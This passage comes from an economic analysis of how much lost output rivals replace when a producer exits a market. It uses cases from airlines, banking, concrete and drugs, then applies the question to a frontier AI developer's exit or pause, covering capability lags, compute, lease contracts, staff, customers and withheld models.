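The five quarters run from two quarters before the filing to two quarters after it. Only the medium airports had a statistically significant fall over the whole period. At small airports, flights dropped and then recovered within months.

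The last column gives upper bounds, because many bankrupt airlines kept flying. If the airline had cut only half of its flights, R at medium airports would have been about 0.07. Borenstein and Rose suggest two reasons why rivals might not replace lost flights. An airline's other routes may make it the only one that can run a particular flight profitably, or the airline may have been offering more flights than the market could support. They did not test which reason applied.

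Closing a bank branch can reduce one kind of lending briefly and another for years. *Essays on Banking and Local Credit Markets* (Nguyen's thesis, 2015) found that mortgage lending near a closed branch fell only temporarily, but the number of new small-business loans was 13 percent lower for several years, even after new banks had entered. A mortgage lender can rely mostly on standard documents, but lending to a small firm often depends on what a banker has learned about it over the years, and the new banks lacked that knowledge.

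Branches often close because local business is poor, which would reduce lending anyway. To avoid this problem, Nguyen (2019), in *Are Credit Markets Still Local?*, studied closings that followed mergers, when the combined bank had branches to consolidate. A closing cut annual small-business lending nearby by an estimated $453,000, or about 10 percent, for up to six years. The effect did not extend beyond 6 miles. Amberg and Becker (2024), in *Banking Without Branches*, found that branch closures in Sweden also reduced lending, mainly to small and risky firms with little collateral.

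A larger withdrawal had a similar effect. The four biggest US banks cut their small-business lending sharply from 2008. *The Decline of Big-Bank Lending to Small Business* (Chen, Hanson and Stein, 2017) compares counties and finds that total small-business credit fell where these banks had held a larger share, so other banks evidently did not make up the difference at once.

In ready-mix concrete, a lost competitor can go unreplaced for years even though a new plant takes little time to build. Collard-Wexler (2013), in *Mergers and Sunk Costs*, studied 449 isolated US towns and estimated how much local demand a plant needs to open and how much it needs to stay open. Opening requires much more demand, because owners can recover little of their investment apart from the trucks. In simulations, a merger between a town's only two firms left it without a second firm for 9 or 10 years. However,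 these results are for the number of firms, not the amount of concrete produced. Builders have few alternatives, so the remaining firm may have supplied most of the missing output at a higher price.

Kulick's *Horizontal Mergers, Prices, and Productivity* did measure output, using census data on concrete plants from 1977 to 1992. Plants bought by a nearby rival made about 12 percent less than comparable plants, while nearby plants outside the merger showed no measurable increase in output. If these estimates are right, R for such a sale is about 0.88, close to the 0.93 in the hypothetical market where the leader sold its plant to a rival. But the quantity estimates are imprecise, and the fall was significant only at the 10 percent level.

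Established oil refineries have sometimes replaced lost capacity without newcomers. Almost 30 US refineries, most of them small, closed in the early 1990s, but total capacity held at 15.4 million barrels a day because other refineries gradually expanded, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Hostile operating climate augurs further closures for U.S. refiners*. But in 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand for fuel, closures cut capacity to its lowest level since May 2016, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported. In January 2026 it was 18.2 million barrels a day, still below its earlier peak of nearly 19 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA* (2026). Without a comparison group, these totals cannot show how much capacity would have existed if the refineries had stayed open.

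### Why the cases may mislead

Researchers and journalists study shortages far more often than smooth replacements, which makes R look lower than it usually is. ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, studied drugs that had gone into shortage and found that sales had fallen by 28 to 35 percent. Callaway Kim and colleagues studied reported supply problems, most of which caused no shortage, and found that purchases fell by an average of only 5 to 7 percent.

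Most exits in the larger samples, by contrast, probably involve minor producers, whose output is easier to replace. The 13 percent figure for discontinued drugs is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a company with half the market exits.

Low prices also complicate the comparison, because they can both drive a producer out and discourage others from replacing it. In such a market, total output might have fallen even without the exit. When a producer leaves a profitable market on principle, rivals can profit by serving its customers, so they should replace more of its output than the generic drug cases suggest.

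Regulation often changes at about the same time as a producer exits, as it did when Wyeth stopped making DTaP vaccine and when 3M gave up PFOS. 3M's exit made the EPA's rule on new uses possible, so some of the rule's effect should be credited to the exit, but not everything that followed.

### Questions to ask about a proposed exit

US merger regulators have long asked whether new entry would be timely, likely and sufficient to replace lost competition. The last three questions below adapt those tests to lost output.

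1. How much would the producer have made if it had stayed? If it was about to shrink or close anyway, its exit removes little.
2. Will someone else take over its working plant, staff or inputs? If a buyer keeps the plant running, total output may hardly fall.
3. Will buyers still want the product? If most of them switch to something else, its output will stay down, and the question becomes how much of the substitute others will make.
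4. Can the remaining producers, together with newcomers that are close to production, make the missing amount? This depends on how much they would have to grow and how much spare capacity they have.
5. Would it pay them to do so? The price has to cover the cost of the extra output, and rivals have to expect the gap to last long enough to recover any new investment. The reason for the exit may also apply to them.
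6. How soon could they deliver, and how much harm or benefit would come from the delay?

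## How concentrated is frontier AI, and how hard is it to enter?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The exit of a frontier developer raises the same questions as the exit of a vaccine maker or a chipmaker, but it is less obvious what to count as its output.

### Three kinds of output

A developer trains AI models and sells services that run on them, such as chatbots and coding tools. It is sometimes also the first to reach a new capability, which nobody could use or misuse before then.

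Suppose a developer sells 20 of every 100 units of AI services and trains two of the ten leading models each year, then leaves the market. If it had stayed, it would have reached a new capability in January, two months before its nearest rival.

| Output | What rivals do | R after 1 month | R after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | add 2 units at once and 16 within a year | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Models | train no extra models | 0 | 0 |
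| The new capability | reach it in March | 0 | 1 |

Rivals can serve most of the departing producer's customers once they have more chips. They have little reason to train extra models, because they can run as many copies of an existing model as their chips allow.

A business that relies on a coding tool cares about the first row, while someone who fears that AI will help people build weapons may care more about the third, since a single capable model could be enough to do harm. If the rival stays two months behind where the departing company would have been, every later capability also arrives two months late, but the delay does not grow.

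### How many developers are close to the frontier?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's scores and release dates show how long other developers took to release a model that matched it to within half a point:

| Developer | First model to match GPT-5 | Months after GPT-5 |
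|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.6 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max preview, April 2026 | 8.4 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 8.5 |

xAI scored 148.9 that month, just below the threshold. OpenAI had two rivals within four months and seven within nine. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that three to five US companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier.

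If OpenAI had left just before it released GPT-5 and nothing else had changed, GPT-5's level of capability would have arrived about three months later. Google's or Anthropic's exit alone would not have delayed it, but the exit of all three would have delayed it by eight months. These figures are rough, because the capability scores have margins of error of several points and companies may finish a model long before they release it. They also assume that the followers learned nothing from the leaders.

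The number of rivals matters even if no company is consistently ahead. Suppose n equally good developers each reach a capability at a random time within the same W months. The first arrives after W/(n + 1) months on average, so removing one developer delays the capability by

W / (n × (n + 1))

If W is six months, the average delay is one month with two developers and six days with five. As in Cournot's model, the effect of an exit shrinks roughly with the square of the number of firms. But if the departing developer would usually have been first, the delay is closer to its whole lead over the next developer.

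### How long do the leads last?

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

But a company can hold the lead for longer than any of its models. OpenAI led for 194 days in a row from September 2024, first with o1-mini and then with o1. It led again for at least 161 days in 2025, with three successive models, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. However, Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

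Every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei gave similar figures in November 2026. In his view, the gap between US companies seldom exceeds a few months, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. He was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a substantial concession, so he had some reason to emphasize small gaps.

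Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for some skills, including six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for working out how to assemble furniture from photos. The AI newsletter Interconnects cautions that these comparisons use simple test setups instead of the tools models use in practice.

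The lag also depends on how it is measured. Kimi K2.6 came out more than eight months after GPT-5 but only five months after the first model to reach its score, because it overtook several earlier models at once.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a rival three months behind trails by as much progress as a rival six months behind did a year earlier.

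### Who has the compute and the customers?

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five US developers used at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Developer | Compute (million H100s) | Share of the five | Growth the others need to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
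| OpenAI | 1.74 | 28% | 40% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 26% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 19% | 24% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 16% | 19% |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 | 10% | 11% |

These are central estimates, and the order is uncertain near the top: Google's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

Growth that rivals had already planned does not count as replacement. This matters because the growth required looks small for an industry in which OpenAI has tripled the electrical power of its computers every year. Suppose a developer with 20 of 100 units leaves, and the others' 80 units triple every year as planned. After three months the others have 105 units, more than the whole industry had before. If the developer had stayed and grown at the same rate, the total would have been 132. R is therefore 0 for compute, even though nobody would notice a fall in the total.

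To replace the lost output, rivals need more chips than they were already going to get, and there were few to spare in April 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, although the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora partly to free up compute, and Anthropic was limiting use at peak hours, according to Tech Brew (2026).

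OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a rival might take over the leases if one of them left. There is also a great deal of AI compute outside the leading developers, but a rival would have to pay other users to give it up. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts the five companies' share at probably under half of the world total.

Revenue is more concentrated than compute. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI take 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, a group that excludes Google and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue reached $105 billion by August 2026, according to Epoch AI. Evli, an asset manager, cites Bloomberg figures of $65 billion for Anthropic in July and $40 billion for OpenAI in August. On those figures, OpenAI would have had to increase its revenue by more than 160 percent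 to make up for the loss of Anthropic's.

Chinese developers have a much larger share of use than of revenue. Their share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, rose from about 20 percent in June 2025 to 48 percent a year later, Evli reports. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenRouter's users are probably not typical of AI customers. Still, if a leading US developer left and its customers moved to cheap Chinese models, the amount of AI they used could recover while revenue stayed down.

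### What does it cost to reach the frontier?

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ and DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴, though it labels the first two figures speculative. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the final training runs cost about $690 million, $90 million and $13 million, which is only part of the total cost.

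A developer must also pay for the experiments it uses to decide what to train, which took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's training costs at $4.1 billion for 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, including what it needed to serve customers, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. Its computers used between 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts of power in 2025, so one gigawatt of data centre capacity, enough for a leading developer at the time, cost very roughly $13 billion a year.

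A newcomer can rent this computing capacity instead of building it, so less of the spending is sunk than in chipmaking. If it leaves the market, it can sublet the computers if its contracts allow. But it cannot recover the cost of training a model that nobody wants, and models become outdated within months.

Investors have been willing to pay for this, at least for companies they know. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. A newcomer without customers would probably find it much harder to raise that much.

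Legal barriers matter most for Chinese companies. US export controls restrict their access to the best chips, and at the end of 2025 they owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI. New safety rules could also favour established developers. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that slowing AI development at the largest companies would strengthen them just as others are trying to catch up.

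### Three attempts to catch up

| Entrant | Model | Time taken | Resources | Months behind the first model to reach its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | about 2 years from its founding | about 50 times the training compute of V4-Pro | 3 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, April 2026 | under 3 years from its founding | about 10²⁵ calculations for the training run | 8.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | about 9 months from setting up a new AI group | compute worth about a million H100s | 4 |

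Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later it matched a model OpenAI had released three months earlier. By April 2026 it had fallen about eight months behind, even though it had raised $20 billion in a single funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. SpaceX, which bought xAI, now rents out some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

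DeepSeek spent far less on its training run and stayed further back. Its revenue is also small, in the order of a billion dollars.

Meta had trained leading open-weight models for years before it fell behind and started again with a new group in 2025. It already had the chips, data and money, so it was not a true newcomer. By September 2026 it ranked third among developers on a separate index, after Anthropic and OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

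An established technology company can therefore return to the frontier within a year, and a well-funded start-up can get close in about two. But these are three of the most successful attempts. They also began when entry was cheaper, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling every year.

### Will rising costs leave fewer developers?

The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can serve it more cheaply than several. Training is a large fixed cost, which a company can spread over more sales as it gains customers. The company can also use the same model to write code, translate and answer questions. In a later article, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), they describe fierce competition among developers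 but warn that these economies of scale and scope may concentrate the market in future.

Revenue and spending figures show how this could happen. In the version of Cournot's model used above for entry costs, a market worth S supports n firms if S/n² covers what each must spend. If S is $105 billion a year and each developer must spend $4.1 billion a year on training, as Anthropic did in 2025, the market supports five. If each must spend $20 billion, about half of Anthropic's latest annual rate of spending on compute, the market supports only two. Developers compete on quality, so the entry cost rises with the size of the market, as in Sutton's account of endogenous sunk costs.

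There were more than two developers in 2026 for several reasons. Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from other businesses, and investors are betting on future revenue. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue has also been growing faster than their spending on compute, which leaves room for more firms if they can win some of the customers. Serving customers is also expensive, and took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so the argument for natural monopoly is stronger for training models than for selling services.

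The main counterargument is that followers can reach the same capability later for much less money. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei estimated that costs fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with half the leader's budget can match the leader's model after six months, and one with a quarter of the budget can match it after a year.

DeepSeek matched GPT-5's score in eight and a half months, using about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. At the rate described above, this should have taken about 17 months. The compute estimates could be wrong, or the compute needed to reach a given score may now be falling faster.

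Followers may also have kept up through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this with thousands of fake accounts, and that it also credits chip smuggling and access to foreign data centres for helping them stay close. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. If Anthropic is right about distillation, some followers would progress more slowly without a leader to copy.

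Open-weight models can replace some of a departed developer's services without matching the frontier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. Any cloud company with spare chips could run such models without training its own. This would raise R for services even if only two or three companies could afford to train the next frontier model.

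### How much of the know-how is exclusive?

Developers keep many of their methods secret, but rivals often find similar ones quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish its training method. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, in January 2025.

Still, chips and money are not enough. Some companies evidently knew how to use their compute better than others. Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, although it had probably had less compute than OpenAI or Google at the end of 2025. xAI fell behind despite having hundreds of thousands of chips, and Meta had to start again even though it had far more compute than DeepSeek.

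The know-how that produced these differences seems to have been scarce, but more than one company had it. Google and Anthropic each matched GPT-5 within four months of its release, too soon to have started from nothing, so they must already have had most of the necessary skills. A company can also acquire these skills fairly quickly by hiring from its rivals, as Meta did for the group that built Muse Spark.

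## Where would a departing AI developer's computers, staff and customers go?

Google and Meta run their models largely in their own data centres, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. If OpenAI or Anthropic left, the companies that own its rented chips would still want to earn money from them. The rental contracts would partly determine how soon someone else could use the chips.

Anthropic disclosed the terms of its contracts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, and in later amendments.

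### What Anthropic has agreed to rent

By 10 November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion is expected before the end of 2030.

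*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists the main contracts in the October filing. TPUs are AI chips that Google designed.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPUs) | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases | only after a default |
| SpaceX (Nvidia chips) | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
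| Google (TPUs) | at least $114.5 billion | to July 2033 | only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon (partly its own chips) | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft (Nvidia chips) | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | only for breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale (Nvidia chips) | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | only for breach, late delivery or poor availability |
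| Lambda (Nvidia chips) | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | partly, if Lambda cannot secure a site in time |
| AMD (its own chips) | probably over $20 billion | from 2027 | only if AMD breaches the contract |

Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPUs, which suppliers would deliver between 2028 and 2031.

Suppliers have yet to deliver most of this capacity. Only 8 percent of the $900.9 billion is due in the first year, and payments generally rise as the machines arrive. Some may never arrive. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval.

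The remaining 76 percent is close to the share Reuters found in an earlier draft of the prospectus, where about 80 percent of a planned $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

Other companies would probably want a departing developer's chips. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customers have consistently wanted more than its compute could supply. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. That was about half of its compute spending in the quarter, and it paid much more per unit than under its long-term contracts. Anthropic has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but it is unlikely to have paid so much extra if it had chips to spare.

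### Who would pay, and who would control the chips?

Anthropic's contract with Amazon requires it to pay at least $110 billion, even if it stops using Amazon's machines, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. If it had paid $30 billion by the time it stopped, it would still owe $80 billion. Its contract with Google has a similar clause.

Such a clause determines who pays, but it does not require the machines to stand idle. Amazon owns them and would gain by selling computing time on them to someone else. If the contract reserved them for Anthropic, Amazon would need Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic could agree in return for a smaller bill. Both companies would therefore usually want the machines back in use. Tom's Hardware does not mention in its list of cancellation terms whether Anthropic may sublet the machines.

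A developer that leases chips directly has more control over them. The Broadcom leases bind both sides unless one defaults, so a developer that kept paying could probably leave the chips switched off. Anthropic is moving towards such leases and dedicated data centres, partly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with it.

A developer that left in order to reduce the world's AI compute could keep everything idle for a while, but its shareholders would lose a great deal of money. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Observer reports that Anthropic expected its share sale and a private placement to bring in another $84.6 billion after fees at $74 a share. The final price was $83, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*, so it probably received somewhat more. If Anthropic had no revenue and no other costs, this money would cover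 its commitments for a little over two years, assuming the payments due between late 2027 and 2030 were spread evenly.

If Anthropic stopped paying, its suppliers and their lenders would bear some of the loss. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and network equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference.

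Suppose $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $20 billion. Broadcom pays $9 billion, and the new company and its lenders lose the remaining $11 billion. The buyer could then start using the equipment again. A default can therefore be ruinous for the tenant's creditors without taking much compute out of use for long.

### SpaceX's chips and Anthropic's models

Although SpaceX owns xAI, it rents much of its compute to Anthropic. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share prospectus on the first agreements, from May 2026. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. The fee would be lower in May and June 2026, while the capacity was built up. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX was also training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time.

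At that rate the agreements were worth about $45 billion. The two companies then enlarged them, raising the maximum to $84.5 billion in the draft that Reuters saw in September and to $120.5 billion by October. The monthly cost will be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. At $2 an hour per H100, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 2.1 million H100s, more than Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. This comparison is rough because SpaceX may charge a different price for that much computing power.

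The two companies are less firmly committed to each other than the headline figure suggests. Neither can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either can cancel on 90 days' notice, and 90 days at the full rate cost about $9 billion.

SpaceX's deal with Anthropic shows that a developer may rent its chips to a direct competitor, and that those chips can start running the competitor's models within weeks. It isn't a full exit, because SpaceX still develops AI. If Anthropic left, SpaceX could take the chips back for Grok or rent more of them to Google, which is already a customer. Anthropic could not prevent this by continuing to pay, because either company can end the agreements.

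Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are among Anthropic's largest suppliers, also develop their own models. If Anthropic left, they could use its freed chips themselves without waiting for a new customer.

### How much compute would the industry lose?

Suppose frontier developers together use 100 units of compute, and one of them, which uses 20 units, leaves at the start of the year. The other developers eventually rent its chips and use them as well as it did. The table shows how much of the industry's compute would be missing over the first year.

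| What happens to the 20 units | Loss if capacity would have stayed constant | Loss if capacity would have tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Idle all year | 20% | 20% |
| Others rent them after six months | 10% | 7.5% |
| Others rent them at once | 0% | 0% |
| Others rent the existing chips at once, but suppliers cancel the leaver's new ones | 0% | 10% |

In the last column, every developer's capacity would have tripled steadily during the year, so the leaver's would have grown from 20 units to 60. Other developers also take over the leaver's new deliveries in every row except the last. The last row matters for a company like Anthropic, which has ordered far more compute than it has received. In that row, even if others rent all the leaver's existing chips on the first day, the replacement rate, R, for compute is only 0.5 over the year, because half the compute the leaver would have used never arrives.

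Suppliers would probably not cancel all the new capacity. Advanced chip production is already scarce, so other buyers would take many of the chips the departing developer had ordered. Unfinished data centres are more likely to be cancelled, since lenders may have agreed to finance them because of the developer's contract. A building designed for the developer's needs might also have to wait for a new tenant.

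A 90-day notice period has a smaller effect. If the chips stood idle for those 90 days and then went to other developers, the industry would lose about 5 percent of its compute in the first year, assuming constant capacity.

However, the new tenants may not be frontier developers, because many other companies also use AI compute. If half of the 20 units immediately went to those other companies, frontier developers as a group would have 10 percent less compute, even though no chips were idle. R would be 0.5 for frontier compute but 1 for AI compute as a whole.

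### What slows reuse?

The type of chip may be the biggest obstacle to reusing the computers. Google's TPUs account for about half the value of the deals in the October filing. UA.News reports that an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies can use them. Google could run its own models on the TPUs, but a developer whose software works only on Nvidia chips would have to adapt it before using them.

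Anthropic has avoided depending on one type of chip by writing software that distributes work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. A rival with similar software could take over most of Anthropic's capacity, while one without it could immediately use only the Nvidia part, just under a third of the deals by value.

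The size of some sites is another obstacle. Amazon's Rainier campus serves only Anthropic. Few other companies could use all of it, and splitting it among many smaller customers would take time. The departing developer would also have to delete its models and its customers' data before anyone else used the machines, and a new tenant would want to check that the machines were secure before loading its own secret models.

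These obstacles matter more for training than for serving customers. A training run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks, so a fault in unfamiliar equipment can delay the whole run. A company can spread customers' requests over smaller groups of chips and add more groups as it gets them working.

### Would the staff join rivals?

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Only some of them know how to train frontier models, but rivals would compete hard for those people if the company closed. Most agreements not to join a competitor are unenforceable in California, although employees may not take trade secrets with them.

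*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that even a pause could drive researchers to rivals. Researchers who improve a model's capabilities would lose their main work. They tend to have high status and long records at the company, so they could rally other employees against the decision or leave together. If they joined a developer that had not paused, their skills and inside knowledge would speed up its work. A company that expected this would be reluctant to pause.

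The essay's main evidence is that OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023 after the board dismissed Sam Altman. The threat showed how much power employees can have, but they were defending a popular chief executive, and he returned before they had to carry it out. Employees who joined a company because of its concern for safety might react differently to a pause made for safety reasons.

There is better evidence that researchers who do move can help a new group catch up. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Meta hired from its rivals for the group that built Muse Spark. But both groups also had a lot of money and compute, so their success does not show how much these researchers contributed.

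The essay suggests that companies warn employees early, plan other projects for them, or offer several years of paid leave. Paid leave would be affordable, since paying 1,000 researchers $1 million each to stay away from rivals for a year would cost $1 billion, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's cash in September. Employees' shares are a harder problem, because a researcher who holds $10 million in shares loses $5 million if a pause halves the price. One commenter on the essay therefore recommends paying staff mainly in cash.

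Other commenters disagree about how disruptive a pause would be. One points out that software companies often move people between very different teams, and that those who run servers or prepare data could carry on much as before. Another doubts that keeping researchers away from rivals would help for long, arguing that skilled researchers are scarce mainly because few people have had access to large computing clusters, and that rivals would train more researchers.

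These remedies are more limited in an exit than in a pause. A company that plans to resume can offer staff their old work back, but one that is closing can only pay them to wait. How much time this gains depends on how quickly their knowledge becomes outdated, which in AI may take only months.

### Could customers switch?

Most of Anthropic's customers could leave quickly even if it stayed in business. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that companies that pay by usage provide about 80 percent of its revenue. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had firmly committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter alone.

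Many customers also already have an account with another supplier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who bought its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These customers could switch to another model through the same account, without negotiating a new contract or setting up new payments.

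Technical changes could take longer. A company may have written its instructions and tests for one model, and another model may fail at tasks the first one handled, so the company would need to check the replacement before trusting it with important work. Switching should be easy for someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions and harder for a bank that has built the model into its software.

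Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments. These contracts make it harder to switch while Anthropic is operating, but they would not bind customers for long after an exit, because Anthropic could no longer provide the service.

Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. If Anthropic left, rivals could therefore win a large part of its sales by signing only a few companies. But those customers would need a lot of capacity at once and might have to divide their work between several suppliers.

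Rivals could serve Anthropic's customers with much less compute than Anthropic has. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to paying customers and 7 percent to free users. At least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. If the leaver with 20 units split its compute the same way, rivals would need only about 7 of those units to serve all its users, provided they were equally efficient. They could use the rest to train their own models. R for services could therefore reach 1 while most of the leaver's chips were still idle.

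### What would happen to the investors' money?

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $132 billion. But if it exited, it would owe its suppliers far more than it held, and creditors normally have to be paid before shareholders. Its commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX alone total at least $389.9 billion, according to Kahn. Much of the money investors gave Anthropic could therefore end up with companies that develop competing models.

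If Anthropic stopped, it would never receive some of the funding it has been promised. Amazon has agreed to lend it up to $15 billion in stages as it reaches targets for computing capacity. Google can tie $30 billion in funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt that can convert into shares, to cover lease payments. These companies could offer the same support to another developer that wanted their chips.

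Investors who had planned to buy Anthropic's shares could buy its rivals' shares instead. This would help a newcomer that had the staff but not the money to rent compute. It would help established rivals less at first, since money cannot immediately increase the supply of chips. If they all bid for the same capacity, much of the extra money would go into higher rents until new data centres opened.

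## What have AI developers' pauses shown so far?

No leading AI developer has left the market. The nearest evidence comes from developers that withheld a finished model or stopped training for a while, mostly in 2026. They kept selling their other models, so these pauses are weak evidence of how rivals would replace a departed developer's services. The pauses are better evidence of when new capabilities reach the public.

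### Finished models that Anthropic withheld

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude but kept testing it internally instead of releasing it. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a similar product, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. If Anthropic would otherwise have released Claude at once, its decision delayed the public's access to such a chatbot by about three months. After that, withholding Claude made little difference to what the public could use. Amodei had wanted to avoid starting a race, but one began anyway. He told TIME he suspected the decision was right, though "not totally clear-cut".

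In April 2026 Anthropic announced a far more capable model, Claude Mythos, but called it too dangerous for the public and gave access only to selected organisations. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

If Anthropic lost only part of its lead, no rival had a model as good as Mythos before June, so the public got this level of capability four months later than it could have. But Amodei gave no figure for the lead, and he was defending his company's record. Five other developers caught up with GPT-5 in April, but that does not show how close anyone was to Mythos.

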